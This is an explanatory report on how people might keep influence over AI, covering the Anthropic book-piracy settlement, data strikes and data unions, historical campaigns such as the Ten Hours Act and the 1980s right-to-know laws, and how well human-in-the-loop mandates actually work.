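AP (2026) reported that in July a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude chatbot. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. That is 300 times the invented fund's yearly payment of $10, though authors get it only once and usually share it with their publishers.

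The authors' first advantage was that each eligible book had a US copyright registration, which identified an owner and allowed a court to award between $750 and $150,000 without proof of financial loss. The lawyers could compare the pirated files with those registrations to produce a list of claimants. Three authors sued, and the court let them represent all the others. Few writers would have gone to court alone over $3,000, but the lawyers expected a share of $1.5 billion, and that concentrated stake gave them a strong reason to pursue the case.

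Authors and publishers claimed about 91% of the books. By comparison, the Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the median claims rate was 9% in the consumer settlements it studied. A $10 payment would probably lead to a claims rate closer to 9%.

Someone who has posted a thousand restaurant reviews has almost none of the authors' advantages. They have probably never registered a copyright, can't easily show which company copied the reviews, and would have to prove a loss when theirs is close to zero. Many authors were left out too. Anthropic had taken millions of books from pirate sites, but many of the files were duplicates or books without a timely US registration.

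The settlement is also a poor guide to what training data is worth, because Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal and that only the piracy was wrongful. Buying one copy of each eligible book at $20 would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million. A company that buys its copies may therefore owe authors nothing more, unless other courts disagree with Alsup. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), the judge who approved the deal rejected objections that the payout was too small. Even a larger payout would only compensate authors for past piracy, without giving them a say over how Anthropic trains its next model.

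### What happens when people withhold data

A data union would need its own leverage, without a piracy case to rely on. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products, to test how much leverage it might have. In a boycott, people stop using the service, while in a data strike they keep using it but delete their history and stop providing new data.

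A moderately large strike lowered the accuracy of recommendations to about that of the best systems in 1999. Strikers no longer got personal recommendations, and everyone else got recommendations from a model trained on less data. Because strikers could still watch the films, they gave up much less than they would have in a boycott.

But even a moderate strike needs many people. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* estimated that it would take 30% of Netflix users, or about 55 million people. Vincent and colleagues cite surveys in which 28% to 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had boycotted or deliberately bought a product for political reasons. This shows that many people are willing to act, but they were not all acting against one company at the same time.

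Smaller groups could still have some effect. *Data Leverage* (2020) suggests that strikers could concentrate on one film genre or recruit the heaviest users, whose data matters most. But such groups are hard to keep together. *Sync or Sink* (2025) points out that earlier theory on how groups can influence a model through their data assumed perfect coordination. In a real group, some members will misunderstand the plan or lose interest, so organizers should expect to need more people than the theory suggests.

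Language models are harder to strike against than recommenders because a language model can learn French history from thousands of sources, while a recommender needs data on what a particular customer watched last week. Fan and colleagues trained models on a large collection of web pages, with and without the sites that by January 2025 had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Those sites supplied 8% of the text. Leaving them out made no real difference to the models' general knowledge. The average score on ten tests was 42.8% without the sites and 42.5% with them.

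When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, the score was still 42.6%. A likely reason is that other sites republish news articles. After sites that had opted out were removed, the collection still had about three-quarters as many documents with long passages matching New York Times pages as before. A newspaper can therefore block a crawler from its own site and still have its articles used to train a model.

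These were small models, and on one of the tests they scored 32% where guessing would get about 25%, so the experiment can't show what the largest models would lose. Excluding major medical publishers did hurt performance on medical questions, which suggests that people with specialized knowledge that few others publish have more leverage than people who write about everyday subjects.

Timing is another weakness. A company that has already copied a forum can keep the copy and the trained model unless a law makes it delete them. A developer can choose to respect later refusals when it trains a new model. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) removed material from older web collections if the sites had since blocked popular AI crawlers. But a website's owner decides whether to block crawlers, so the people who posted on a forum have no say unless the owner asks them.

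AI companies also need less human writing than they once did. They train models partly on text from other models and on mathematics and coding problems whose answers software can check. They still want recent news, private records and expert judgment, so the people who supply those will probably keep some leverage the longest.

### Who gets the money

By the start of 2026, AI companies were paying for a good deal of data, but most of the money went to large owners. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit kept the money, which would have come to about 82 cents a year for each of its roughly 73 million daily users at the time.

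Creators' shares depended on their contracts and on how their publishers behaved. HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book, half of what an AI company would pay for a three-year license, and let them refuse. The academic publisher Informa sold Microsoft access to its content for an initial $10 million, and some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them. In late 2025 Universal and Warner settled lawsuits against AI music companies and agreed to license music to them, with a promise that artists could choose whether to take part.

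In Pluralistic's *United We Stand*, the writer Cory Doctorow compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, because the bullies just take more money. His best example is sampling, the use of short pieces of old recordings in new songs. Once courts required permission for samples, the three largest record labels made musicians sign away control over them. Companies could likewise require people to sign away a new right to refuse AI training, or the rights to their voices.

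Doctorow prefers rights that creators hold collectively and can't sign away. Australian authors receive a payment based on how many of their books are in public libraries, whatever their publishing contracts say. This payment is their second-largest source of income, after advances and ahead of royalties. A similar fund for AI training would pay creators directly, though it would not let them refuse to let their work be used. Doctorow also admits that some organizations that collect money for artists have stolen from them.

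Collective licenses for AI are newer. The Swedish music rights society STIM introduced one in September 2025, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that year that it was developing one for books and other publications. These licenses let a developer pay one organization for the work of thousands of people. They are most useful to creators too minor to get their own deals, but do nothing for people who have never published professionally.

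Some people are already paid to supply data. They label images, rate chatbots' answers or review disturbing posts, often for contractors in lower-income countries. In May 2023 more than 150 of these workers voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union, and in 2025 unions from nine countries set up an alliance of content moderators. These workers have an employer, a wage and work to withhold, so they can organize much more easily than people who supply data by accident. But a contractor may move their work to another country, as can happen to call center agents.

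| Scheme | Who can use it | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Data coalition | Anyone who joins | A vote on terms, and perhaps a small payment |
| Authors' settlement | Owners of about 482,000 books | A one-time payment |
| Blocking crawlers | Website owners | A veto over future copying, if developers respect it |
| Publishers' and record companies' licenses | Large owners, and creators with good contracts | Payment, and sometimes a right to refuse |
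| Pool that creators can't sign away | Every creator in the trades it covers | A payment |
| Data workers' union | Mainly its members | A say over pay and conditions |

### Making it cheaper to organize

The data coalition would reach the most people and give them a vote, but it would be the hardest to organize. The European Union's 2022 Data Governance Act recognizes data cooperatives but doesn't require companies to bargain with them.

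In *Constructing Countervailing Power*, Andrias and Sachs propose using law to make it easier for people with little money to organize. They would start by giving groups an explicit right to organize, because that encourages members to see a shared problem. The law would also give organizations a steady income and places to meet without surveillance, and protect members from retaliation. It would require the other side to bargain, give organizations a role in government decisions, and protect strikes and protests.

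Under their plan for tenants, a union could have dues deducted from rent, and the landlord would have to negotiate over rent and repairs. The same approach to data might let a union contact a platform's users through the platform and stop the company from closing organizers' accounts. Members could suspend the use of their data during a dispute, much as tenants could withhold rent.

Automatic dues would make the $10 payment a significant source of political funding. If each of the billion contributors gave 5% of it, or 50 cents, their organizations would have $500 million a year. Andrias and Sachs report that all American labor unions together spent $889 million on federal lobbying between 1998 and 2020. Data unions could collect that much in less than two years without soliciting donations. They could use the money to campaign for things that matter more to members than $10, such as limits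 on surveillance or a right to challenge automated decisions. Andrias and Sachs also cite research finding that policymakers favor the wealthy less when ordinary people belong to large, politically active organizations.

Organizing people who supply training data would be difficult. Andrias and Sachs think people organize best when they already know each other, share an identity and can win something concrete. A billion people who have posted something online don't meet that description. Patients with the same rare disease or the volunteers who run a large forum might, and their data would also be harder to replace. Starting with such groups seems more realistic, but they could accept a deal that covers only themselves as easily as workers in any trade could.

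A data union would also need Congress or another legislature to act first, and Andrias and Sachs concede that their proposals would be hard to enact. American workers won a legal right to bargain in 1935 after years of protest by industrial workers and the unemployed. The industrial workers could already stop a factory, and people who supply data have not yet shown similar leverage over language models.

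## What past campaigns show about narrow interests and general protections

The 1935 law that gave American workers a right to bargain collectively covered millions of people who had never joined a protest, but it left out farm and domestic workers. Other campaigns have also had mixed results. British textile workers in the 1840s and American chemical workers in the 1980s won rules that also protected many other people. Chicago's meatpacking workers gained little from a food scandal that began with an account of their hardship. In 2004, American tobacco growers accepted a payment, but the public health bill tied to it failed.

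Cases like these make success look more common than it is. Historians are more likely to study a campaign that ends in a law than one that wins nothing, which may leave only a few petitions in an archive. Even the two disappointing cases here produced a law. These cases can show how a protection spreads or fails to spread, but not how often protections spread.

### The Ten Hours Act of 1847

From the 1830s, working men in the textile towns of Yorkshire and Lancashire formed "short-time committees" to campaign for a ten-hour day. The historian J. F. C. Harrison, in *Ten Hours Act*, names Richard Oastler as their organizer in the factory districts, and Lord Ashley and John Fielden as their champions in Parliament. Most of the men couldn't vote, and many members of Parliament thought grown men should bargain over their own hours. So the campaign asked for limits on the hours of children, and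 later of women and teenagers. According to EBSCO's *Factory Act*, workers who demonstrated in 1833 hoped that limiting children's hours would limit their own too.

This hope was reasonable because one engine drove many of a mill's machines, and the men depended on women and children to do much of the work around them. If the women and children had to go home after ten hours, the owner would probably have to stop the engine. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, confirms that people generally expected the 1847 law to limit how long the machinery ran.

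Parliament was slow to agree, limiting women and teenagers to twelve hours a day in 1844 and rejecting a ten-hour bill in 1846. *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters* (Gash, 1973) records that Fielden's bill passed both houses with large majorities in 1847. Luck helped, because many landowners in Parliament were angry with manufacturers over the repeal of tariffs on grain, and many mills were already running short hours in a trade slump.

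The Act limited women and young people aged 13 to 18 in textile mills to ten hours on weekdays and eight on Saturdays. When trade revived in 1849, some owners still ran their mills for fifteen hours a day by having the protected workers come and go in relays. An inspector could tell from the lit windows how long a mill was open, but checking each worker's hours was much harder, according to the encyclopedia article *Factory bill*.

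In 1850 Parliament restricted women and teenagers to working between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. That stopped the relays for them, but it also made their working day half an hour longer than the one they had won. The new rule did not cover children, so owners could still use them to help the men after the women had left. Parliament extended the rule to children in 1853, and according to *The Industrial Revolution*, the shorter day soon became customary for men too.

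Many men therefore got a shorter day about six years after the Act, through custom but with no legal right to it. People who worked outside textile mills, such as servants and farm laborers, got nothing. Nobody gained a say over their hours either, since Parliament set them and lengthened them in 1850.

Britain had more than 200,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s, and power looms were destroying their trade. In the 1830s Fielden also backed a bill to set minimum pay for them, but Parliament rejected it. The weavers were desperate and had the same champion as the mill workers, but mill owners could do without them. People whose whole job AI can do are more like the weavers, while workers whom a company still needs to run its AI systems are more like the women and teenagers in the mills.

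### Chemical workers and their neighbors

In 1977 workers at a California pesticide plant learned that a chemical they handled had made them sterile. The same chemical later turned up in drinking water across the state. By then unions and local safety groups were demanding that employers tell workers what they were breathing and touching, which became known as the right to know.

The labor historian Alan Derickson describes in *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* (2025) how these groups sought allies. In Philadelphia, a worker safety group called PhilaPOSH helped set up a coalition in 1979 that grew to more than forty organizations, including neighborhood associations and local branches of the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society. Residents of Bridesburg, an industrial part of the city, had begun organizing that year over polluted air. Their cancer death rate was twice the national rate, according to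 the Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know*.

At a Philadelphia city council hearing in October 1980, an auto workers' activist opened a gas canister marked only "X17". Council members scattered and pleaded to know what they were inhaling. The canister held compressed air. The committee voted for the right-to-know bill, which passed in January 1981. It required employers using any of 450 chemicals to label the containers and file safety information with city agencies, where anyone could ask to see it, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Philadelphia Worker and Community Right-to-Know Act*. Roughly 18 states and 30 local governments later passed some kind of right-to-know law, by the Public Interest Law Center's count.

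Chemical companies that sold across the country now faced different rules in each place. The Reagan administration had withdrawn a proposed federal rule in 1981, but it issued one in November 1983, largely to override as many state and local rules as possible. The federal rule was weaker than activists wanted and at first covered only manufacturing, but it gave workers in states without a law a right to labels, safety sheets and training. AI companies that ask Congress to override state laws could likewise end up with a national rule, though it might not be worth having.

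Residents got their own federal law after a disaster. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, whose subsidiary ran the plant, had a similar plant in West Virginia. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which made companies disclose the hazardous chemicals they stored and released. People living near a plant could use that information even if they had no connection to a union.

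They could also sue over missing reports. Companies often understated their chemical use or filed nothing, and the Public Interest Law Center brought six complaints against Philadelphia polluters, which all ended in settlements or similar agreements. In 1998 the Supreme Court limited this right, ruling that a group couldn't sue a company that had already filed its overdue reports when the case began. Most Californians can't bring similar suits under the state's new AI laws, which mostly leave enforcement to officials.

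The alliance held because each side had something the other lacked. The historian Edith Jeffrey points out that workers knew which practices inside a plant were dangerous, while environmentalists could mobilize far more people. Information is also easy to share, since a company that has written a safety sheet for its workers can give the neighbors a copy at almost no cost.

The federal workplace rule didn't cover many state and local government employees, who depended instead on state laws such as Pennsylvania's 1984 act. Knowing about a danger also didn't give workers the power to stop it, so activists went on to campaign for a "right to act" on what they had learned. Derickson counts power over decisions among the goals the movement has yet to achieve.

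### *The Jungle* and the food laws of 1906

Upton Sinclair, a socialist writer, went to Chicago in 1904, soon after the city's meatpacking workers had lost a strike. His novel *The Jungle* (1906) follows an immigrant family through injuries, debt and low pay. Sinclair wanted readers to care about the workers, but many cared more about a few passages on rats and spoiled meat, as he later complained.

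President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago, and they confirmed that the plants were filthy. On June 30, 1906, he signed two laws. The Meat Inspection Act put federal inspectors in plants that sold meat across state lines, and the Pure Food and Drug Act banned mislabeled or adulterated food and medicine. Sinclair can't take much credit for the second law, because women's clubs, state food officials and the government chemist Harvey Wiley had wanted one like it for years. Congress had let well over a hundred food bills fail since 1879.

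The largest packers had something to gain too. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that they welcomed federal inspection, which reassured foreign buyers and was harder for small competitors to afford. They fought over the details, though, and persuaded Congress to have taxpayers pay for the inspectors.

The public got safer meat and the packing workers got somewhat cleaner buildings. Neither law dealt with the workers' pay, hours or injuries, and the big packers didn't accept a lasting union until around 1940. Consumers didn't get a say either, though they did get inspectors working for them.

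Sinclair in effect found the workers a huge group of allies, but those allies shared only one of the workers' problems, and Congress solved that one. A call center union that campaigns on customers' long waits runs the same risk. California's customer service law entitles callers to speak to a person, who can be in another country.

### The tobacco buyout of 2004

Since 1938, federal quotas had limited how much tobacco American farmers could sell, which kept the price up. Mathis and Snell, in *Tobacco in Transition* (2007), describe how lawsuits, imports and health campaigns put the system under growing pressure. The quotas for the two main kinds of tobacco fell by more than half after 1997. Many growers also had to rent quota from landowners who grew no tobacco, and rents were rising.

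Growers wanted the government to buy out tobacco quotas, and health groups wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate cigarettes, but neither side could easily get its bill through Congress alone. More than 100 health and farming groups signed a joint statement of principles in 1998, according to Medical Xpress (2015), and a presidential commission that included both sides endorsed a buyout in 2001. Farm leaders who had long opposed FDA regulation began to accept it. One of them, Larry Wooten, said growers would support reasonable FDA legislation as "part and parcel" of a buyout, according to a report from the time on Fox News (2015).

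In July 2004 the Senate voted 78–15 to join the two measures and attach them to a corporate tax bill. The House version of the bill included a buyout but not the FDA powers. In October, negotiators from the two chambers kept the buyout and dropped the regulation. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-State Lawmakers Vote Against $2 Billion More for Growers* (2004) reports that four lawmakers from tobacco states voted against an extra $2 billion for growers because the proposal also included FDA authority.

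The growers' representatives in Congress thus turned down more money in order to keep the public protection out. The case doesn't quite fit the pessimistic account of concentrated groups, because farm leaders had been willing to accept the general rule, and politicians who opposed it for other reasons removed it. Still, the health groups lost their best means of bargaining, because growers who had been paid no longer needed their votes.

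The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* (2004) describes a buyout that would pay about 416,000 quota owners $7 a pound and about 57,000 active growers $3 a pound, in installments over ten years. About 359,000 of the quota owners were landlords who didn't grow tobacco. An average North Carolina grower, who harvested 45,000 pounds and owned a third of the quota for it, would get roughly $239,000, and an average Kentucky grower about $46,000.

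Hired farmworkers had no quota and didn't share the farm's risk, so they got nothing. The final law also dropped the Senate's money for tobacco-growing communities. Tobacco companies paid about five cents a pack for the buyout, but they could expect leaf prices to fall by 20% to 30%. Some health advocates had valued the quotas as a limit on tobacco production, and the law removed that limit too.

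Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, welcomed parts of the law but thought its supporters had conceded too much. The FDA could order companies to reduce nicotine but not to remove it, and it could not regulate tobacco still on the farm. Growers and manufacturers got nonvoting seats on its scientific advisory committee. Advocates had negotiated the basic terms years earlier, when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and didn't reopen them when that changed.

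The break between growers and cigarette companies may have helped the public more than the failed bargain did. Fallin and Glantz (2015) found that the five main tobacco states made rapid progress on smoke-free laws from 2003, after growers stopped siding with the companies and restaurants and hotels dropped their opposition. The split began before the buyout, so the payment did not cause the split. The episode suggests that a hard-hit group can sometimes help the public just by no longer defending an industry.

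### Do unions win more for everyone than for themselves?

In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), the economists Freeman and Medoff concluded that most union political successes in the United States had been general labor and social laws, which helped workers as a whole and not only union members. For example, unions had supported the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the federal law on workplace safety. They had kept older laws that protected particular industries but had failed to expand that protection through new laws. When Congress voted on major legislation about unions themselves, it passed bills they opposed and rejected bills they favored.

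Twenty years later, Freeman (2005), in *What Do Unions Do?*, thought the finding had held up, citing a review by Masters and Delaney. He added that unions won general laws by working with other groups. In the 1990s, unions failed to stop employers from permanently replacing strikers, to reform labor law or to block the North American Free Trade Agreement.

This supports the view that organized groups can protect everyone, but less strongly than it seems to. A popular law such as a higher minimum wage might have passed without union help. Employers also fight hardest against laws that strengthen unions, so those laws would fail more often even if unions cared about them most.

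The pattern is also discouraging for protecting influence, because unions did well with laws that gave people safety or money and badly with laws that would have given workers more power. The proposals that lost were a ban on replacing strikers, which would have helped workers keep their leverage, and labor law reform, which could have made it easier for people without a union to form one. Roughly the same thing happened with California's AI bills in 2025 and 2026.

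Kaplan and Naidu's more recent review, *Between Government and Market* (2024), is more cautious. They found almost no quantitative research on what union lobbying achieves. Unions lobby for minimum wages and safety rules that help nonmembers too, but they also lobby for trade barriers and sometimes support mergers that raise prices for customers and share the gains with workers. Kaplan and Naidu cite Matto Mildenberger's study of Australia, Norway and the United States, in which unions in polluting industries joined businesses in opposing climate policy.

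Unions also differ in whom they think they represent. Some keep membership small to protect a limited number of good jobs, while others try to recruit everyone. Kaplan and Naidu describe research on dockworkers by John Ahlquist and colleagues, which found that the West Coast union took a broader view of its members' interests than the East Coast union did. The West Coast union refused to unload South African ships during the boycott of apartheid. It had also sold its work rules in 1960, so a union can make a narrow deal about its own jobs and still take risks for strangers. Ahlquist and colleagues concluded that leaders can ask members to take such risks only after delivering on pay and conditions.

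In nineteenth-century Sweden, unusual frosts drove many people to emigrate. In one of the studies in the review, Karadja and Prawitz found that in the places these emigrants left, the remaining workers joined unions and went on strike more, and municipalities were more likely to extend voting rights. A likely reason is that workers who could leave were harder to replace and could demand more. AI could reduce workers' influence by making labor less scarce, which is a reason to doubt that unions will keep winning rights for everyone as they have in the past.

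### What seems to help a protection spread

Five yes-or-no conditions might explain the different results, but they can combine in 32 ways and there are only four cases. The comparison can therefore suggest explanations but can't test them.

| | Ten Hours Act | Right to know | Food laws of 1906 | Tobacco buyout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefited beyond the campaigners | Many men in the mills | Neighbors of chemical plants | Consumers, more than the workers in the novel | Few people until a separate law in 2009 |
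| Who missed out | Workers outside textile mills | Many public employees, without a state law | Packing workers, on pay and injuries | Farmworkers, tobacco towns and, until 2009, smokers |
| Shared hazard | Long hours in the same building | Yes | Only dirty meat | No |
| Hard to apply to one group only | Yes, after Parliament stopped the relays | Fairly | Yes for meat, no for working conditions | No |
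| Campaigners needed allies | Yes | Yes | Workers did, food reformers didn't need the workers | Yes, until the tax bill |
| Triggering event | A slump and a split among the powerful | Bhopal, for the 1986 law | The novel | None for the FDA powers |
| Narrow demand could succeed alone | Hardly | Yes, as in the 1983 workplace rule | Yes | Yes |
| What people gained | Shorter hours | Information and a limited right to sue | Inspection | Money |

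Smoking on planes is the clearest example of a shared hazard. Congress banned it on flights of up to two hours in 1988 and up to six hours in 1989, despite fierce opposition from the tobacco industry. Glantz and colleagues call the ban the one unequivocal public health victory over tobacco in Congress. Flight attendants and passengers breathed the same air, so a ban that protected one group also protected the other.

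Some uses of AI come close to this. A wrong recommendation from hospital software can hurt a patient and end the career of the nurse who followed it. But when a call center agent or an illustrator is out of work, customers don't share the loss, and some pay lower prices. Everyone shares the loss of civic influence, but few notice it, so it is unlikely to bring people together.

AI mostly fails the second condition, because software makes it easy to treat people differently. A company can connect callers in California to a person and leave everyone else with a chatbot, much as mill owners used relays to keep the engine running. Rules about how a developer trains a model might reach people outside the state that passes them. Training a separate model for each state would be expensive, so a requirement in one large state could change the model that people elsewhere get. Even then, a developer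 could give the same model different instructions in different places.

Most groups that AI threatens need allies. Freeman reports that union households' share of American voters fell from 26% in 1980 to 15% in 2000, and a union that can't win alone has good reason to ask for something the public wants too. But a weak union also has less to offer its allies. Dockworkers can close ports without anyone's help, and they have won some of the strongest and narrowest protections against automation. Groups with enough power to win alone may therefore have less reason to seek protections that also cover other people.

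AI will probably produce scandals, and some will lead to laws. Legislators tend to fix whatever shocked people, as they did in 1906, so a scandal about chatbots and children is likely to produce protections for children. A slow loss of influence may never cause a single shocking event like the Bhopal gas leak. Campaigners can partly make up for this by preparing early. Philadelphia passed its right-to-know ordinance almost four years before Bhopal, and food reformers had been drafting bills for more than 25 years before *The Jungle*. A group that has already written a general rule could use a narrower scandal to get it passed.

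The last condition looks hardest to meet for AI, because a company or legislature can usually offer threatened workers a buyout or a carve-out. The tobacco case also shows how fragile a deal between two groups can be. Seventy-eight senators voted for both halves, but three months later one half had been dropped. The link held better in the mills and chemical plants, where it was part of the work itself. When the engine stopped, everyone's work stopped, and anyone who read the label on a drum got accurate information. A nurse's right to overrule hospital software works in a similar way, because a hospital can't easily give nurses that right without also benefiting patients.

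## Whether requiring a human in a decision keeps influence in human hands

A nurse can overrule hospital software only if the hospital still involves a nurse in the decision. A human-in-the-loop mandate requires a person to make, review or be available for a decision that a machine could make. Unions like these rules because they keep members employed, and politicians like them because few voters want a machine to decide alone. According to Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, from the White House's national framework to new state bills.

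### Four duties

A mandate can require a person to be reachable, to review a machine's decision, to make the decision, or to answer for the result. These duties give people very different amounts of influence.

The least demanding requirement is that a human be reachable. California's customer service law, AB 1609, lets callers ask for an agent, but that agent may have no power to reverse the chatbot's decision. The caller gains some influence only if the agent has time to listen, can see the file and can change the outcome.

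Reviewers need evidence from outside the system, which is why SB 947, California's law on automated dismissals, mentions personnel files and witness interviews. Reviewers also need time. In two months of 2022, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account.

A person who decides reaches their own judgment and treats the machine's output as advice at most. AB 1979 is meant to preserve that role for California's clinicians. To fill it, they need enough skill to judge a case without the software, and people can lose that skill if they rarely practice it. They also need protection from retaliation when they disagree with the software.

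Making a person answer for the result gives anyone who is injured somebody to sue or complain about, but it prevents harm only if the person responsible had enough control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked, but her job was to watch the car for hours in case she had to intervene, and people are bad at that kind of work. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame while the company that built the system escapes it.

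| Duty | What the person needs | Sign that the duty is symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Be reachable | Time to listen, the file, power to change the outcome | The person can only repeat the machine's answer |
| Review | Time, outside evidence, skill, power to reverse | Approvals take seconds |
| Decide | Everything a reviewer needs, plus protection for disagreeing | Managers question only decisions that depart from the machine's |
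| Answer for the result | Enough control to have prevented the harm | Blame falls on someone who had little chance to stop it |

### How well people check machines

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 40 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. He thought the rules could even do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid blame. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works, and then get public approval, before adopting a system. That would give the public a say as well as the reviewer.

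A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues provides some evidence for his view. Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Those without an automated aid missed about 3% of the important events, while those with one missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag. Experts can also be misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

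In other experiments, people made little use of the algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, describes a study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, by Green and Yiling Chen, people assessed defendants awaiting trial, some with the help of a risk score. Those who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but were still significantly less accurate than the score alone.

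Real judges often overrule algorithms too, according to the same review. They have legal authority and fairly secure jobs, which most reviewers lack. A 2025 study found that some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it didn't have. Overruling an algorithm keeps influence in human hands, but it doesn't guarantee that people will use that influence fairly. In sentencing, a defendant's race helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants got longer sentences.

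The most thorough summary of this kind of research is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, though 0.64 better than people alone. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved results by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person worsened them by 0.54.

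Suppose software gets 90 of 100 cases right and a reviewer working alone would get 75. The reviewer then checks the software's answers, correcting four of its ten mistakes but overruling seven of its right answers. Together they get 87 right, more than the reviewer alone but fewer than the software alone.

That reviewer had real influence because 11 decisions came out differently, whereas a reviewer who approved everything would have scored 90 and had none. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against the claim that a human check makes decisions more accurate, but it is less informative about whether the check preserves influence. Accuracy still matters for influence, though. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. If adding a person makes results worse, hospitals and agencies will have a good argument for removing the person,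 and anyone defending the mandate will need a reason other than accuracy.

Better tools can help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited relevant documents for people checking the papers in debt cases where the person sued never responded. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent on each legal requirement fell by more than 25%. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. The study found no evidence that they caught fewer of the real problems, which could happen if they read only what the software cited. Nobody else checks on behalf of the people sued in these cases, so a good review could help them a great deal.

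*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is theoretical or relies on controlled studies of artificial tasks, which leaves a large gap in the evidence about oversight in practice. The usual models of oversight also assume that a person receives a single output, such as a risk score, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks, and some of those steps may by then be hard to undo.

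### What European law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in defining what a human check must involve. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when someone has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for a person to step in.

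A 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court makes it harder for employers to escape this rule by having someone click "approve". As OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains, a decision can count as automated even if a person takes part, provided the person has no real effect on the outcome. The case was about a loan, and the court held that the credit score, not the bank's staff, determined the outcome. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's human review of drivers it had removed from its app was merely symbolic.

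The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, which include most AI used to hire, promote, monitor or dismiss workers. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, though OnLabor notes that it is not yet clear how. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm DLA Piper points out that this wording draws attention to workplace conditions as well as software design. Systems that only prepare a person's work without significantly affecting it can be exempt, so employers will have a reason to describe their software that way.

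Workers can't yet rely on these duties. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and managing workers. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, they now begin on August 2, 2028.

The most demanding rules protect people who work through apps. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires that a person make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the training and authority to override automated decisions, and not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A worker can ask for a review and must get an answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

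On paper, this covers nearly everything a reviewer needs and lets the affected worker start the review. It doesn't cover ordinary employees or customers, but about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Most of them are still waiting for the directive to become national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that just four of the 27 countries had done this by December 2, 2026, the day before it was published. Unions warned that some of the others planned to weaken their labor laws.

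### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a smaller role for doctors in prescribing. In October 2026 the state let an app from Nolla Health start prescribing acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. A patient pays $4.99 a month, answers questions and scans their face, and the software chooses from a preapproved list of creams and other topical treatments. The program excludes severe acne and oral drugs.

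For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it, so doctors still decide. The company says two physicians independently approve each one, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

For roughly the next 500 patients, the software issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterward. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes this review as daily, while the company promises it at least weekly. A doctor can correct a mistake, but the patient may already be using the cream. That delay is a minor problem for mild acne but could be a serious one for a heart drug.

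After that, physicians check only a sample, so for most patients a doctor no longer makes the decision. ASCO AI in Oncology reports a weekly sample, and the company describes a monthly sample of 10% of prescriptions. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor would reject 5% of them. A 10% sample would catch about five of those 50. The other 45 patients would have to notice a problem themselves, although they can message a physician for free at any time, and a physician reviews every case that involves a side effect.

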